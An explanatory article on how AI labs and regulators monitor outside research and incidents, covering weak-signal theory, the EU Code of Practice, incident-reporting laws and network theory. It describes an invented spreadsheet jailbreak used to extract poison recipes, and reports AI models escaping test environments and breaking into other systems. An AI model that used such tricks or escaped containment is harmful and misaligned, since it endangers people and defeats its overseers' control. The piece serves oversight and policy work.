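# Early-warning monitoring of outside research and incidents by AI labs and regulators

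## What outside monitoring is and why organisations do it

Outside monitoring is the regular search for signs of danger in information that an organisation did not produce. In artificial intelligence, the organisations with most reason to do it are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, commonly called labs (or "frontier developers" in laws), and the regulators who oversee them. The information comes from research papers, patents, experts' opinions, outsiders who report faults, and records of incidents elsewhere. A channel is an established way for one kind of outside information to reach the organisation, such as a report form or a weekly literature search.

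Suppose a university group posts a paper reporting that instructions hidden in a long spreadsheet can make an AI model answer questions it should refuse. The group tested this on three models that anyone can download. A lab that sells access to a different model, which the group didn't test, now has reason to worry about a problem it had found no sign of in its own records.

Labs also look for problems by testing a model before release and monitoring its users afterwards. Testing includes red-teaming, in which staff or contractors deliberately attack the model to find weaknesses. For monitoring after release, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes automated filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, backed by slower, more thorough checks of the logs. Both methods give a lab information about its own model. Outside monitoring starts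 with someone else's observation, which may well concern the lab's own model too, as when an outsider finds a fault and reports it to the lab.

### Why inside information is not enough

Tests before release cover the failures that somebody thought of, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that real use then brings attacks, purposes and behaviours that nobody foresaw. The spreadsheet trick is one example. A lab could type ten thousand forbidden questions into a chat window, see its model refuse them all, and still not learn of the trick.

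A problem may also appear at another company first. Labs build their models in broadly similar ways, so a weakness in one lab's models may well exist in the others'. People tend to discover it first at the lab with the most users or the most persistent attackers. Other labs that hear about it can then learn from it with little effort.

Evidence of a single incident can be split among cloud providers, partner companies and developers who build products on the model, and Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every indicator of harm. When a harm is slight but spread over many people, the company running the system may be able to detect it only through their reports. Automatic alarms also miss more obvious failures. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some of those people may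 have been the providers' own engineers, so the figure is better evidence of gaps in the alarms than of the value of outside reports.

A regulator has even less inside information than a lab. Apart from any tests it runs itself, everything it knows comes from somebody else, including the labs it oversees.

Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Someone who uses the spreadsheet trick to get a recipe for poison and then poisons a neighbour has caused an incident, while someone who gets the recipe and reports it to the lab has found a near miss. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts both, but the definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, covers only harm that happened. The legal definitions that decide what a company must report are narrower and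 differ by jurisdiction. Near misses are worth collecting because they provide much of the same information as incidents without the harm. Older high-risk industries collect them routinely, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does this for AI.

A lab may hear such news from close partners or distant sources. A close partner is an organisation or person the lab has long known, trusts and is often in contact with, such as a cloud company whose engineers talk to the lab every week. A distant source is one the lab has rare, impersonal or no contact with, such as a university group that nobody at the lab has met. Network researchers distinguish strong ties from weak ties, and they disagree about how much a firm loses by listening mainly to its strong ones.

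### Weak signals

Much of the thinking about early warning in organisations goes back to business strategy in the 1970s. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) started from the fact that most of the firms caught out by the oil crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems. Commentators had blamed earlier corporate disasters on the lack of such systems.

Ansoff argued that managers ignore vague news until it is specific enough to plan with, and by then little time remains. Such news is a weak signal, an early, faint and ambiguous sign of a change that may later matter a great deal. Ansoff ranked these signs on a five-level scale by how much the manager knows. Mankelwicz and Kitahara summarise the scale in *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals* and count the first two levels as weak.

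| Level | What the organisation knows | In the spreadsheet case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some threat is developing | Several researchers remark that long files seem to weaken models' refusals |
| 2 | Where the threat comes from | The university paper points to instructions hidden in spreadsheets |
| 3 | The threat's nature, rough size and timing | The lab tries the trick on its own model, counts how often it works and estimates how soon attackers could use it |
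| 4 | Which responses are open | Engineers have two possible repairs |
| 5 | How a response will turn out | A trial shows how far each repair helps |

Acting early matters because a response takes time. Lead time, the time between someone noticing a signal and the danger arriving, has to be at least as long as the response takes. Suppose a proper repair takes eight weeks, and criminals will start using a trick twelve weeks after a paper describes it. A lab that starts work when the paper appears finishes four weeks before the criminals start. A lab that waits until week ten for independent confirmation has much better evidence but finishes six weeks too late. The early lab takes the risk that the paper is wrong, or true only of the three models it covers. The basic trade-off in outside monitoring is that earlier signs leave more time to respond but are more ambiguous and more often prove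 to be false alarms, meaning items flagged as dangers that turn out not to be.

Ansoff's solution was to match the response to the quality of the information. *Strategische Unternehmensführung und das Konzept der "Schwachen Signale"* (Arnold, 1981), a German critique, explains how this reverses ordinary planning. Planners usually start from a decision and look for the information it needs, whereas Ansoff started from the available information and asked which decisions it could already support. Very vague information justifies only closer watching. Somewhat more specific information justifies flexibility, which for a lab might mean keeping two engineers free or drafting a filter without switching it on. Direct action is justified when the threat is clearly defined. Each of these three responses can apply to the firm's dealings with the outside world or to its internal arrangements, which makes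 six options.

In 1998 the credit union that served employees of Enron, the American energy company, took part in an exercise that asked for the most unimaginable scenario, and the participants chose Enron's bankruptcy. The credit union started by monitoring Enron. Then it found customers elsewhere, separated its computer systems from Enron's and built its own identity. When Enron went bankrupt, the credit union lost about half its customers but survived. George Day, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, told the story in Knowledge at Wharton's *Keeping an Eye on Distant Events*. The case is a single success, and Day's co-author ran the exercise, but it shows that a firm can prepare for a threat it considers improbable without risking the whole business on it.

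The theory has had serious critics from early on. Arnold objected that people may be able to identify weak signals only afterwards, which would make the early-warning system a late-warning system. Arnold also noted that the timing argument requires the manager to know beforehand how long remains before the event, which nobody knows. And a permanent sense of crisis comes to feel normal, so attention fades. Uskali (2005), in *Paying Attention to Weak Signals*, says that Ansoff offered no research results in support and that many later studies of weak signals rely on hindsight. Weak signals are still hard to recognise. When Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BackTrend*, gave seven AI systems the research literature up to the end of 2023, the systems recovered few of the early ideas that later grew.

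These objections weaken the advice about graduated responses less than the hope of knowing in advance which faint sign matters, because watching a topic or drafting a filter takes so little effort that an organisation can do it for several signs that come to nothing.

How weak a signal is also depends on the observer. van Veen and Ortt (2021), in *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, collected 68 descriptions of weak signals, found them inconsistent, and proposed defining weakness as distance from what the observer already knows. Their example is the internet in the 1980s, which was a strong signal to the people who built it and a weak one to the general public. On this view, the spreadsheet paper is a strong signal to its authors, a moderate one to a security engineer and close to noise for a finance director. A lab can therefore strengthen some signals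 by changing who reads them.

### Watching the edges

Day and Paul Schoemaker brought the idea into management practice as "peripheral vision", the ability to detect distant signals, interpret them and act. In *Scanning the periphery* (2005), they pointed to well-known companies that lost market share because they were unaware of emerging competitors, products or technologies.

The pair surveyed 119 global companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Are You a Vigilant Leader*. One question asked respondents to rate their leadership's attitude to the periphery on a scale from "limited and myopic" to "active and curious". According to a note to the article, 23% chose one of the top two scores, 25% chose one of the bottom two, and the rest fell in between. These scores reflect respondents' opinions of their leaders and do not measure how many dangers the companies caught or missed.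 Day also said in an interview that about 20% of companies have the right overall capability, but he did not say there where the cut-off lies.

The same article quotes a management training company's survey of 140 corporate strategists, which had more dramatic results. Two-thirds said that as many as three high-impact competitive events had surprised their organisations in five years, and 97% said their companies had no early-warning system. Even if the figures are accurate, the survey cannot show that such systems work, because all but about four respondents said their companies had none.

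Day and Schoemaker's later research, on 118 companies, is more useful to someone setting up a programme. *How Vigilant Companies Gain an Edge in Turbulent Times*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the most vigilant firms stood out for how systematically they decided where to look and how to explore, rather than for their tools. Day and Schoemaker also advise companies and draw many of their cases from clients, so this is informed opinion more than a controlled result.

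### From a sign to a decision

Day breaks the work into five steps: scope, scan, interpret, probe and act. For a lab or regulator, it helps to divide the work slightly further, into seven steps: deciding what to watch, choosing sources, gathering from each, sorting what arrives, escalating what matters, acting, and checking afterwards what was missed.

Teams start by listing what to watch because they can't read everything. For the largest labs, the law determines part of the list. The rest comes from specific questions. The lab in the invented case, for example, has written down "How might somebody get our model to help with a poison?" Without that question, a paper about spreadsheets would seem irrelevant.

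Next the lab chooses its sources. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, managers in most companies keep to familiar sources and end up with plenty of data and an illusion of control. If this lab relied only on its partners, it would learn of the university paper only when a partner happened to mention it. But the lab also follows the sites where researchers post new papers, and it finds the paper there.

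Organisations often gather this information through horizon scanning, a systematic search of many sources for weak signals, followed by sorting and assessment. In *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval*, Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025), who work on scanning for new medical technologies, contrast it with an ordinary review of evidence. A reviewer starts with a fixed topic, while a scanner often searches as widely as possible, beyond the known field, which brings in a great deal of irrelevant material. Collecting more material does not help by itself. Day gives the example of Mattel, the maker of Barbie, which lost its lead to a rival doll while its customers were getting younger. Mattel probably held the data that would have revealed the shift, but it was spread over some 200 systems that could not easily share it.

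The next step is triage, a first sorting of items into those to drop, those to watch and those to investigate. Day puts the ratio of signals to noise at one to twenty or worse. The lab's reader is tempted to drop the spreadsheet paper, reasoning that the three models in it had weaker safeguards than the lab's own. That may be true, but it is also a convenient conclusion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why We Miss the Signs* argues that organisations get caught out less because decision makers fail to see signals than because they jump to the most convenient or plausible conclusion. The reader can settle much of the matter in an afternoon by asking a colleague to try the trick on the lab's own model, where it works in thirty attempts out of a hundred. This is ordinary testing, but nobody would have thought to run the test without the paper.

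The reader cannot change the model, so they have to escalate the finding, which means passing it to someone who can. Day found that salespeople often hear interesting things but never send them to headquarters, which they regard as a black hole. The advice that follows is to give everyone a known person to send signals to. A warning can still fail after it reaches senior people. Edward Gramlich, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in 2001 about lenders who lured people with poor credit into mortgages they could not afford. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Make Sense of Weak Signals* includes his warning among many danger signs that several large lenders and banks largely ignored until the market collapsed.

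In the invented case, the lab puts a crude filter on uploaded spreadsheets within days, begins the eight-week repair and tells other labs what it found. A regulator with the same paper could not repair anything, but it could ask every lab whether it had tried the trick. If the trick had failed on the lab's model, the lab should have recorded the result and kept the topic on the watch list, since a later version might succeed.

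A busy team will be tempted to skip the last step, which is to look back for earlier traces. When the lab does this some weeks later, it finds that a hobbyist had described the same trick four months before the paper, on a blog the lab did not follow. This shows a gap in the lab's choice of sources. Day and Schoemaker describe a medical diagnostics company that keeps a catalogue of the threats and opportunities it missed. The catalogue showed that the company's managers were good at spotting technological trends but slow to notice changes in consumer sentiment or rivals in neighbouring markets, so they widened their regular scans to cover these areas.

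## What labs and regulators must watch, and what they do

The European Union has the most detailed legal instructions on outside monitoring in AI. Its 2024 AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

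The Act describes these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills in the details. Independent experts drafted the Code over nine months, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published it on 10 July 2025. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must show compliance some other way.

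The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. The safety chapter matters little to many of the 21 because it applies only to models with systemic risk. The experts who chaired its drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have such a model.

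### What signatories have to look for

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the text, which consists of numbered commitments and measures. Each signatory writes a framework, a standing policy for managing systemic risks. It also writes a Model Report, in which it explains to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, why a particular model's risks are acceptable.

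Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather "model-independent information" about each systemic risk, meaning evidence that does not come from testing the developer's own model. It gives eight example methods. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented lab from the previous section, which wants to know how somebody could get its model to help with a poison.

| Method in Measure 3.1 | What the lab might find |
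|---|---|
| Web searches | A forum where people swap ways around models' refusals |
| Literature reviews | The paper on instructions hidden in spreadsheets |
| Market analyses, for example of other models' capabilities | A rival model that is much better at chemistry than any before it |
| Reviews of training data | Signs that somebody has tampered with the chemistry texts |
| Past incident data and incident databases | Two cases in which a poisoner had consulted a chatbot |
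| Forecasts of general trends | An estimate of when a laptop will be able to run a model this capable |
| Expert interviews and panels | A toxicologist's view of which step defeats most amateurs |
| Lay interviews, surveys and community consultations | Teachers' accounts of what pupils ask chatbots |

Model-independent information can come from inside a lab, for instance from a review of its training data. If an outsider reports a fault in the lab's own model, that report is not model-independent, so the Code deals with it elsewhere.

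Measure 3.2 requires signatories to use this material when they design their tests. A signatory that finds the spreadsheet paper, for example, should at least consider trying the trick on its own model, as the invented lab did.

Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release and lists eleven example methods, most of which bring in information from outside. They include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find faults) and regular conversations with the people a model affects. Signatories can also watch software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of how people use the model.

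The same measure requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. A model is exempt if it is about as safe as one the company has already assessed. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow some basic rules, and except in unusual cases they may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. That limit probably helps rival labs as much as the public, since rivals may have no other way to learn about a fault the evaluators find.

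Finally, Measure 9.1 requires signatories to review sources such as police reports, news stories, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs that their model was involved in a serious incident. They must also tell users, and companies that build on the model, where to report such incidents.

### When outside news forces a new assessment

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory begins a risk assessment by listing the risks its model could pose. The list must take account of the model-independent information and of incidents and near misses involving the signatory's own model or similar ones. It must also reflect relevant warnings from the AI Office, the scientific panel that advises it, and other bodies the Office has endorsed for the purpose. The measure covers public releases as well as direct messages, so a signatory must consider a published warning even if nobody sent it one.

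Once a Model Report exists, Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update it and redo the full risk assessment behind it if the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Examples include a serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model", and developments that cast doubt on the tests the lab relied on. An event at another company can therefore be enough to reopen a lab's own assessment. Measure 1.3 requires a review of the framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if, for example, events at the company or with similar models suggest that a risk is no longer acceptable.

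In the spreadsheet case, the paper alone would probably not trigger an update, because the lab could argue that its safeguards are stronger than those of the three models in the study. The lab can no longer argue this once the trick works in thirty out of a hundred attempts in its own test. If the Model Report relied on the model refusing to give poison recipes, the lab then needs a new assessment.

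Measure 7.2 is less conspicuous but may matter more for monitoring. It requires each Model Report to state the foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the signatory has grounds for an update. For example, a lab that says its case depends on nobody using an uploaded file to get past the model's refusals knows to look for reports of that method. If taken seriously, these conditions give the lab and the regulator the same list of things to watch for.

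### What the Code leaves open

Signatories must gather model-independent information, but each of the eight listed methods is optional because the list starts with "such as" and ends with "and/or". The Code sets no search frequency or minimum number of sources, and requires only a breadth and depth "appropriate for the systemic risk". Signatories also make the first judgement about which models are similar to their own and which developments are material.

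Neighbouring measures require signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to test models and to model and estimate risks, but Measure 3.1 sets no such standard for gathering outside information. The AI Office could still demand more, because an introductory clause in the chapter says that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art. It would first have to decide what the state of the art in outside monitoring is, which is much less clear than it is for model tests.

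Some looseness is sensible because a fixed list of sources would soon be out of date and wouldn't suit every risk. A lab worried about cyberattacks should watch malware collections, while one worried about manipulation would learn more from talking to users. Still, the present wording might let a signatory argue that it had complied by running a few web searches and one literature review before each release.

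### Reporting harm and looking for it

The rules on reporting incidents are much more exact. Sidhu and colleagues present the definitions from the AI Act and the California and New York laws. Measure 9.3 of the Code adds deadlines for general-purpose models.

| Rule | Events that a company must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
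| EU Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | The same, plus a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control of a model; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
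| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours |

Article 73 covers what the Act calls high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The labs' duty to report incidents with general-purpose models comes from Article 55, and the Code sets the deadlines, which run from the day the lab becomes aware that its model was involved. After the first report, the lab sends an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

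SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports the 72-hour limit in New York. It says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as a similar Illinois law, SB 315. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

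The definitions differ in odd ways. If someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, a signatory of the EU Code has five days to report it, while California's definition covers the theft only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can be reportable in California before it has harmed anyone, but the EU definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. None of the four rules requires a report for an ordinary near miss. Under the Code, however, near misses can be a reason for a new assessment, and reports on serious incidents should include any patterns of near misses.

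A duty to report harm is also different from a duty to look for it. Suppose somebody uses the spreadsheet trick to get a recipe and kills a neighbour, and a local newspaper mentions that police found chatbot conversations on the killer's laptop. Under the Code, the lab must report the death within ten days of learning that its model was involved. If nobody at the lab hears of the case, the ten days never start. A reporting duty alone therefore gives labs a reason not to look, because a lab that monitors badly will have fewer deadlines to meet.

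Measure 9.1 counters this by making the search compulsory too. The Code also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less afraid of what they might find. (In California the lab would probably have nothing to report even if it read the newspaper. A single poisoning doesn't seem to fit any of the four categories unless somebody had got hold of the weights or the lab had lost control of the model.)

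California has an indirect way to make companies monitor outside research. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). If a lab's framework promises a weekly review of new research, the state could therefore fine the lab for failing to do it. What counts as a violation remains legally unclear, and a cautious lawyer might well advise the lab to promise less.

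### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU rules on general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the AI Office can now demand information and documents, access models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

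Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and that companies with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in the EU, so this account comes from the companies' side.

Later requests concerned a series of incidents in which AI models got out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports such incidents at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new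 models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). That last question is a small example of a regulator following up on outside claims by asking the companies that could confirm or deny them.

It isn't clear how far these powers reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while the lab is still testing it. The powers are also limited in practice because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, as The Future Society and two other civil society groups point out in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

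Whether a lab does its outside monitoring is especially hard to check. The AI Office can rerun a model test and compare the results, but to find out whether a lab read the literature, it would have to ask for search records and notes on what the lab excluded. The measures on gathering outside information do not specifically require signatories to keep these records.

The Office also has few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the evaluation unit, and *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) put the new team at 38. The Code's chairs had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. A more recent report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI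 Office Actually Have?*

### How regulators keep their own lookout

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Company blogs are a good source and regulators should read them, but a regulator that depends on them learns of an incident when everybody else does, and learns only what the company has decided to publish.

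The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had warned of something like this a year earlier. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces alongside the Code, they wrote that the AI Office's staff were excellent but few, and constantly faced urgent deadlines. As a result, it was "nobody's job" to follow developments in the most advanced AI and work out how the Office should respond. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on frontier AI. The chairs were well placed to judge after nine months of working with the Office, though the same statement also argued for a much bigger budget.

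It is unclear whether the Office now has such a unit, though staff there appear to be doing at least part of the work. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Office gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum a survey of technological developments that covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, and that the AI Board, where the member states sit, received a similar briefing two days later. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, but Mätzler describes that role as support for testing and evaluating models. The briefings don't show whether anyone has time to collect this material every week, which was the chairs' point.

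A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also watches for risks. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Article 90 of the Act lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk.

An alert needs the votes of a simple majority of the panel's 60 members, so at least 31. It must include a contact at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, according to ai-act-law.eu. The AI Office must provide a secure interface for sending alerts, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). After informing the AI Board, the Commission can choose whether to use its powers to investigate. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk,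 which brings the company under the stricter duties.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can ask the Commission to request documents or information from a company with the support of only a third of its members, although the AI Office may refuse.

Article 90 looks poorly suited to weak signals. By the time 31 experts agree that a risk is concrete and identifiable, the signal has moved well up Ansoff's scale and part of the lead time has gone. The words "reason to suspect" do lower the standard of evidence, and a majority vote protects companies from alerts based on one member's hunch. Informal contact may be more useful for early warning. Since a special meeting on 9 October 2026, the panel has contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific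 panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel has begun to plan its own work on cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. At the November meeting, the Office invited members to propose further topics, which could let a member raise something odd without winning a vote.

The AI Office also receives reports through a general complaints tool, a channel for companies that build on other companies' models, and a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers. PPC Land says the whistleblower tool is anonymous, accepts reports in any EU language, and has an inbox where staff can ask follow-up questions. The chairs had asked for this kind of whistleblower channel.

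The chairs of the Code cited the UK's AI Security Institute as an example of how to recruit. It used its own headhunters, faster procedures and pay that was unusually high for government to hire people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such staff may recognise signs that a generalist would miss. The institute has no regulation to enforce, which should also leave it more time for monitoring, but it cannot fine a company that ignores its warnings.

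Governments have discussed doing some of this monitoring jointly. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Finland and Norway are leading a proposal to set up an international monitoring body for AI safety. Another 20 countries have signed it, and the EU has backed it. The US administration opposes international regulation of AI.

### What labs say they do

Labs' published frameworks contain little about finding unfamiliar dangers. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, graded the frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

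Most of the twelve labs scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on predefined categories, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and do not define a process for detecting new threats. Without one, a lab would probably depend on luck to notice a new kind of danger that first appears elsewhere.

The grade is only indirect evidence about outside monitoring, however. The part of the assessment on unknown risks centres on open-ended red-teaming, with no fixed list of things to look for, so a lab's score may not reflect how much outside research it reads. The standard is also demanding, and the graders acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field and that scoring involves judgement.

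A lab that adopted the best practices found among the twelve companies would score 47% on identifying risks, while the median lab scored 16%. So at least some companies had already committed to steps that most others had left out.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions. Some commitments had become weaker in later versions without a clear justification. Anyone who wants to know whether a lab has promised to follow outside research should therefore check the exact wording of the current version of its framework.

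Sidhu and colleagues, who studied companies' policies on monitoring after release, likewise see the lack of robust monitoring procedures as a central problem. They drafted guidelines and a reporting template for companies. Much of what they describe is automated screening of the inputs and outputs of a company's own models, which would not pick up a paper about someone else's model.

A lab may do more or less monitoring than its published policy describes. Its researchers may read and share every new paper on attacks even though its framework doesn't mention this, or it may promise regular literature reviews and assign them to someone who never has time to do them. The grading covered what companies had written down, with the caveat that this may not match what they do.

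Regulators can see more, because signatories of the Code have to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, along with Model Reports that describe how they identified the risks. The Office can also ask follow-up questions, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that supplies incorrect or misleading answers.

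## Choosing sources: close partners or distant ones

The EU Code of Practice leaves labs mostly free to choose their outside sources. The easiest sources are the people a lab already talks to, such as staff at other labs, the evaluators it pays to test its models and its cloud providers. These close partners know the subject and answer quickly. But they talk to one another, so they tell the lab many of the same things.

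In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the American sociologist Mark Granovetter judged the strength of a tie by how much time two people spend together, how intense and intimate their relationship is, and what they do for each other. People with a close friend in common usually meet eventually. Granovetter turned this tendency into a rule that if someone has strong ties to two others, those two have at least a weak tie to each other.

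Suppose a lab has strong ties to an evaluator and a cloud company. By Granovetter's rule, the evaluator and the cloud company are in contact too. Anything the evaluator hears can then reach the lab through the cloud company, so the evaluator is not the lab's only route to any news. The same is true of every strong tie, as long as the lab has at least one other. A tie that is the only route to another circle, which Granovetter called a bridge, is therefore almost always weak. But plenty of weak ties lead back into the same circle. For example, an acquaintance at a second cloud company who goes to the same meetings will add little.

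Granovetter's evidence came from professionals and managers near Boston who had recently found a job through a contact. About 17% had been seeing that contact at least twice a week, 56% less often but more than once a year, and 28% once a year or less. These figures cover only job moves. They also don't show that any one acquaintance is more useful than any one friend, because most people have far more acquaintances than close friends.

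Ronald Burt's *Structural Holes* (1992) shifted attention from the strength of ties to the gaps between groups. Nooteboom and Gilsing (2004) explain in *Density And Strength Of Ties In Innovation Networks* that if all of a firm's contacts know one another, they will probably pass on the same information even if the firm rarely speaks to them, and keeping up with them all still takes time. Burt advised dropping some of these overlapping contacts and spending the time on people in groups that have no other link to the firm.

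### Counting the circles

If the lab with the spreadsheet problem has time for five outside contacts, it could choose two rival labs, an evaluator, a cloud company and a consultancy that works for all four. In this example, all five contacts talk to one another, so they form a single circle.

The lab could instead keep one rival lab and the evaluator, and add a university security group, a poison-control centre and a hobbyist who collects ways around models' refusals. Only the rival lab and the evaluator are connected to each other, so the five sources give the lab access to four separate circles.

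Burt's measure of this is called effective size. In its simplest form, it is the number of contacts minus the average number of other contacts each one knows. In the first network, each of the five contacts knows the other four, so the effective size is 5 − 4 = 1.

| The lab's five contacts | Circles reached | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| Five partners who all know one another | 1 | 1 |
| Two partners who know each other, three strangers to everyone else | 4 | 4.6 |
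| One partner, four strangers to everyone else | 5 | 5 |

Close contact also affects how people interpret news. A chapter on family ties in *Knowledge and Networks* describes how frequent, intimate communication makes people's ideas and judgements more alike and how groups with strong ties tend to become closed. If five partners tell the lab that spreadsheet tricks only work on poorly protected models, they may be repeating a shared opinion, not giving five independent judgements.

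### Industries that relied on their neighbours

The best-known study of close ties that went wrong is Gernot Grabher's *The weakness of strong ties* (1993), about the Ruhr, the German coal and steel region. Grabher argued that the relationships that had made the region rich later kept it from adapting. Hassink, in *What Distinguishes 'Good' from 'Bad' Industrial Agglomerations?* (1997), and later writers summarise the argument as three kinds of "lock-in".

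Functional lock-in concerned relationships between firms. Suppliers knew their customers in coal and steel so well that they had little need for marketing departments. Bross and Walter (2000), in *Socio-economic Analysis of North Rhine-Westphalia*, add that many small suppliers depended entirely on these customers, that most did no research of their own, and that they had few or no links to partners outside the industry. Marketing and research staff are the most likely to hear about a new technology or a different kind of customer, so a supplier without them had few people in a position to notice either.

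Cognitive lock-in was a shared worldview that led people to mistake a lasting decline for an ordinary downturn. The mistake was understandable because, according to Bross and Walter, postwar reconstruction and the Korean War temporarily raised demand for coal and steel just as the industries were about to stop growing. The coal crisis came in 1957 and the steel crisis in 1974, but the region did not seriously try to diversify until the 1970s.

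Political lock-in in the Ruhr was a coalition of companies, unions and local politicians who defended the existing industries. Umweltbundesamt (2021), Germany's environment agency, describes the early policies as attempts to preserve coal and steel and soften the social hardship. A politician who subsidises a mine to save jobs may know that coal is in decline, which makes the Ruhr harder to interpret as a missed warning.

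Of the studies in this section, Grabher's comes closest to observing people who failed to notice a danger, but it was also done in hindsight. HCU Hamburg, a university, dates Grabher's project on the Ruhr's networks from December 1987 to December 1990, some thirty years after the coal crisis.

Other regions show that close ties don't always have this effect. Hassink contrasts Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district near Boston. Both were in crisis in the early 1980s. Silicon Valley, with dense social networks and frequent job changes, recovered, while Route 128, with more self-contained companies, did not. *Lock-in, resilience and path development in old industrial regions* (Valdaliso, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) compares two Spanish regions that started from similar positions in the early 1970s and went through the same crises. The Basque Country transformed its industry,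 but Asturias never regained its former position. By 2022, output per person was about €36,000 in the Basque Country and €26,000 in Asturias. Silicon Valley may have recovered because people kept moving between firms and bringing in new ideas, but none of these comparisons measured who noticed what.

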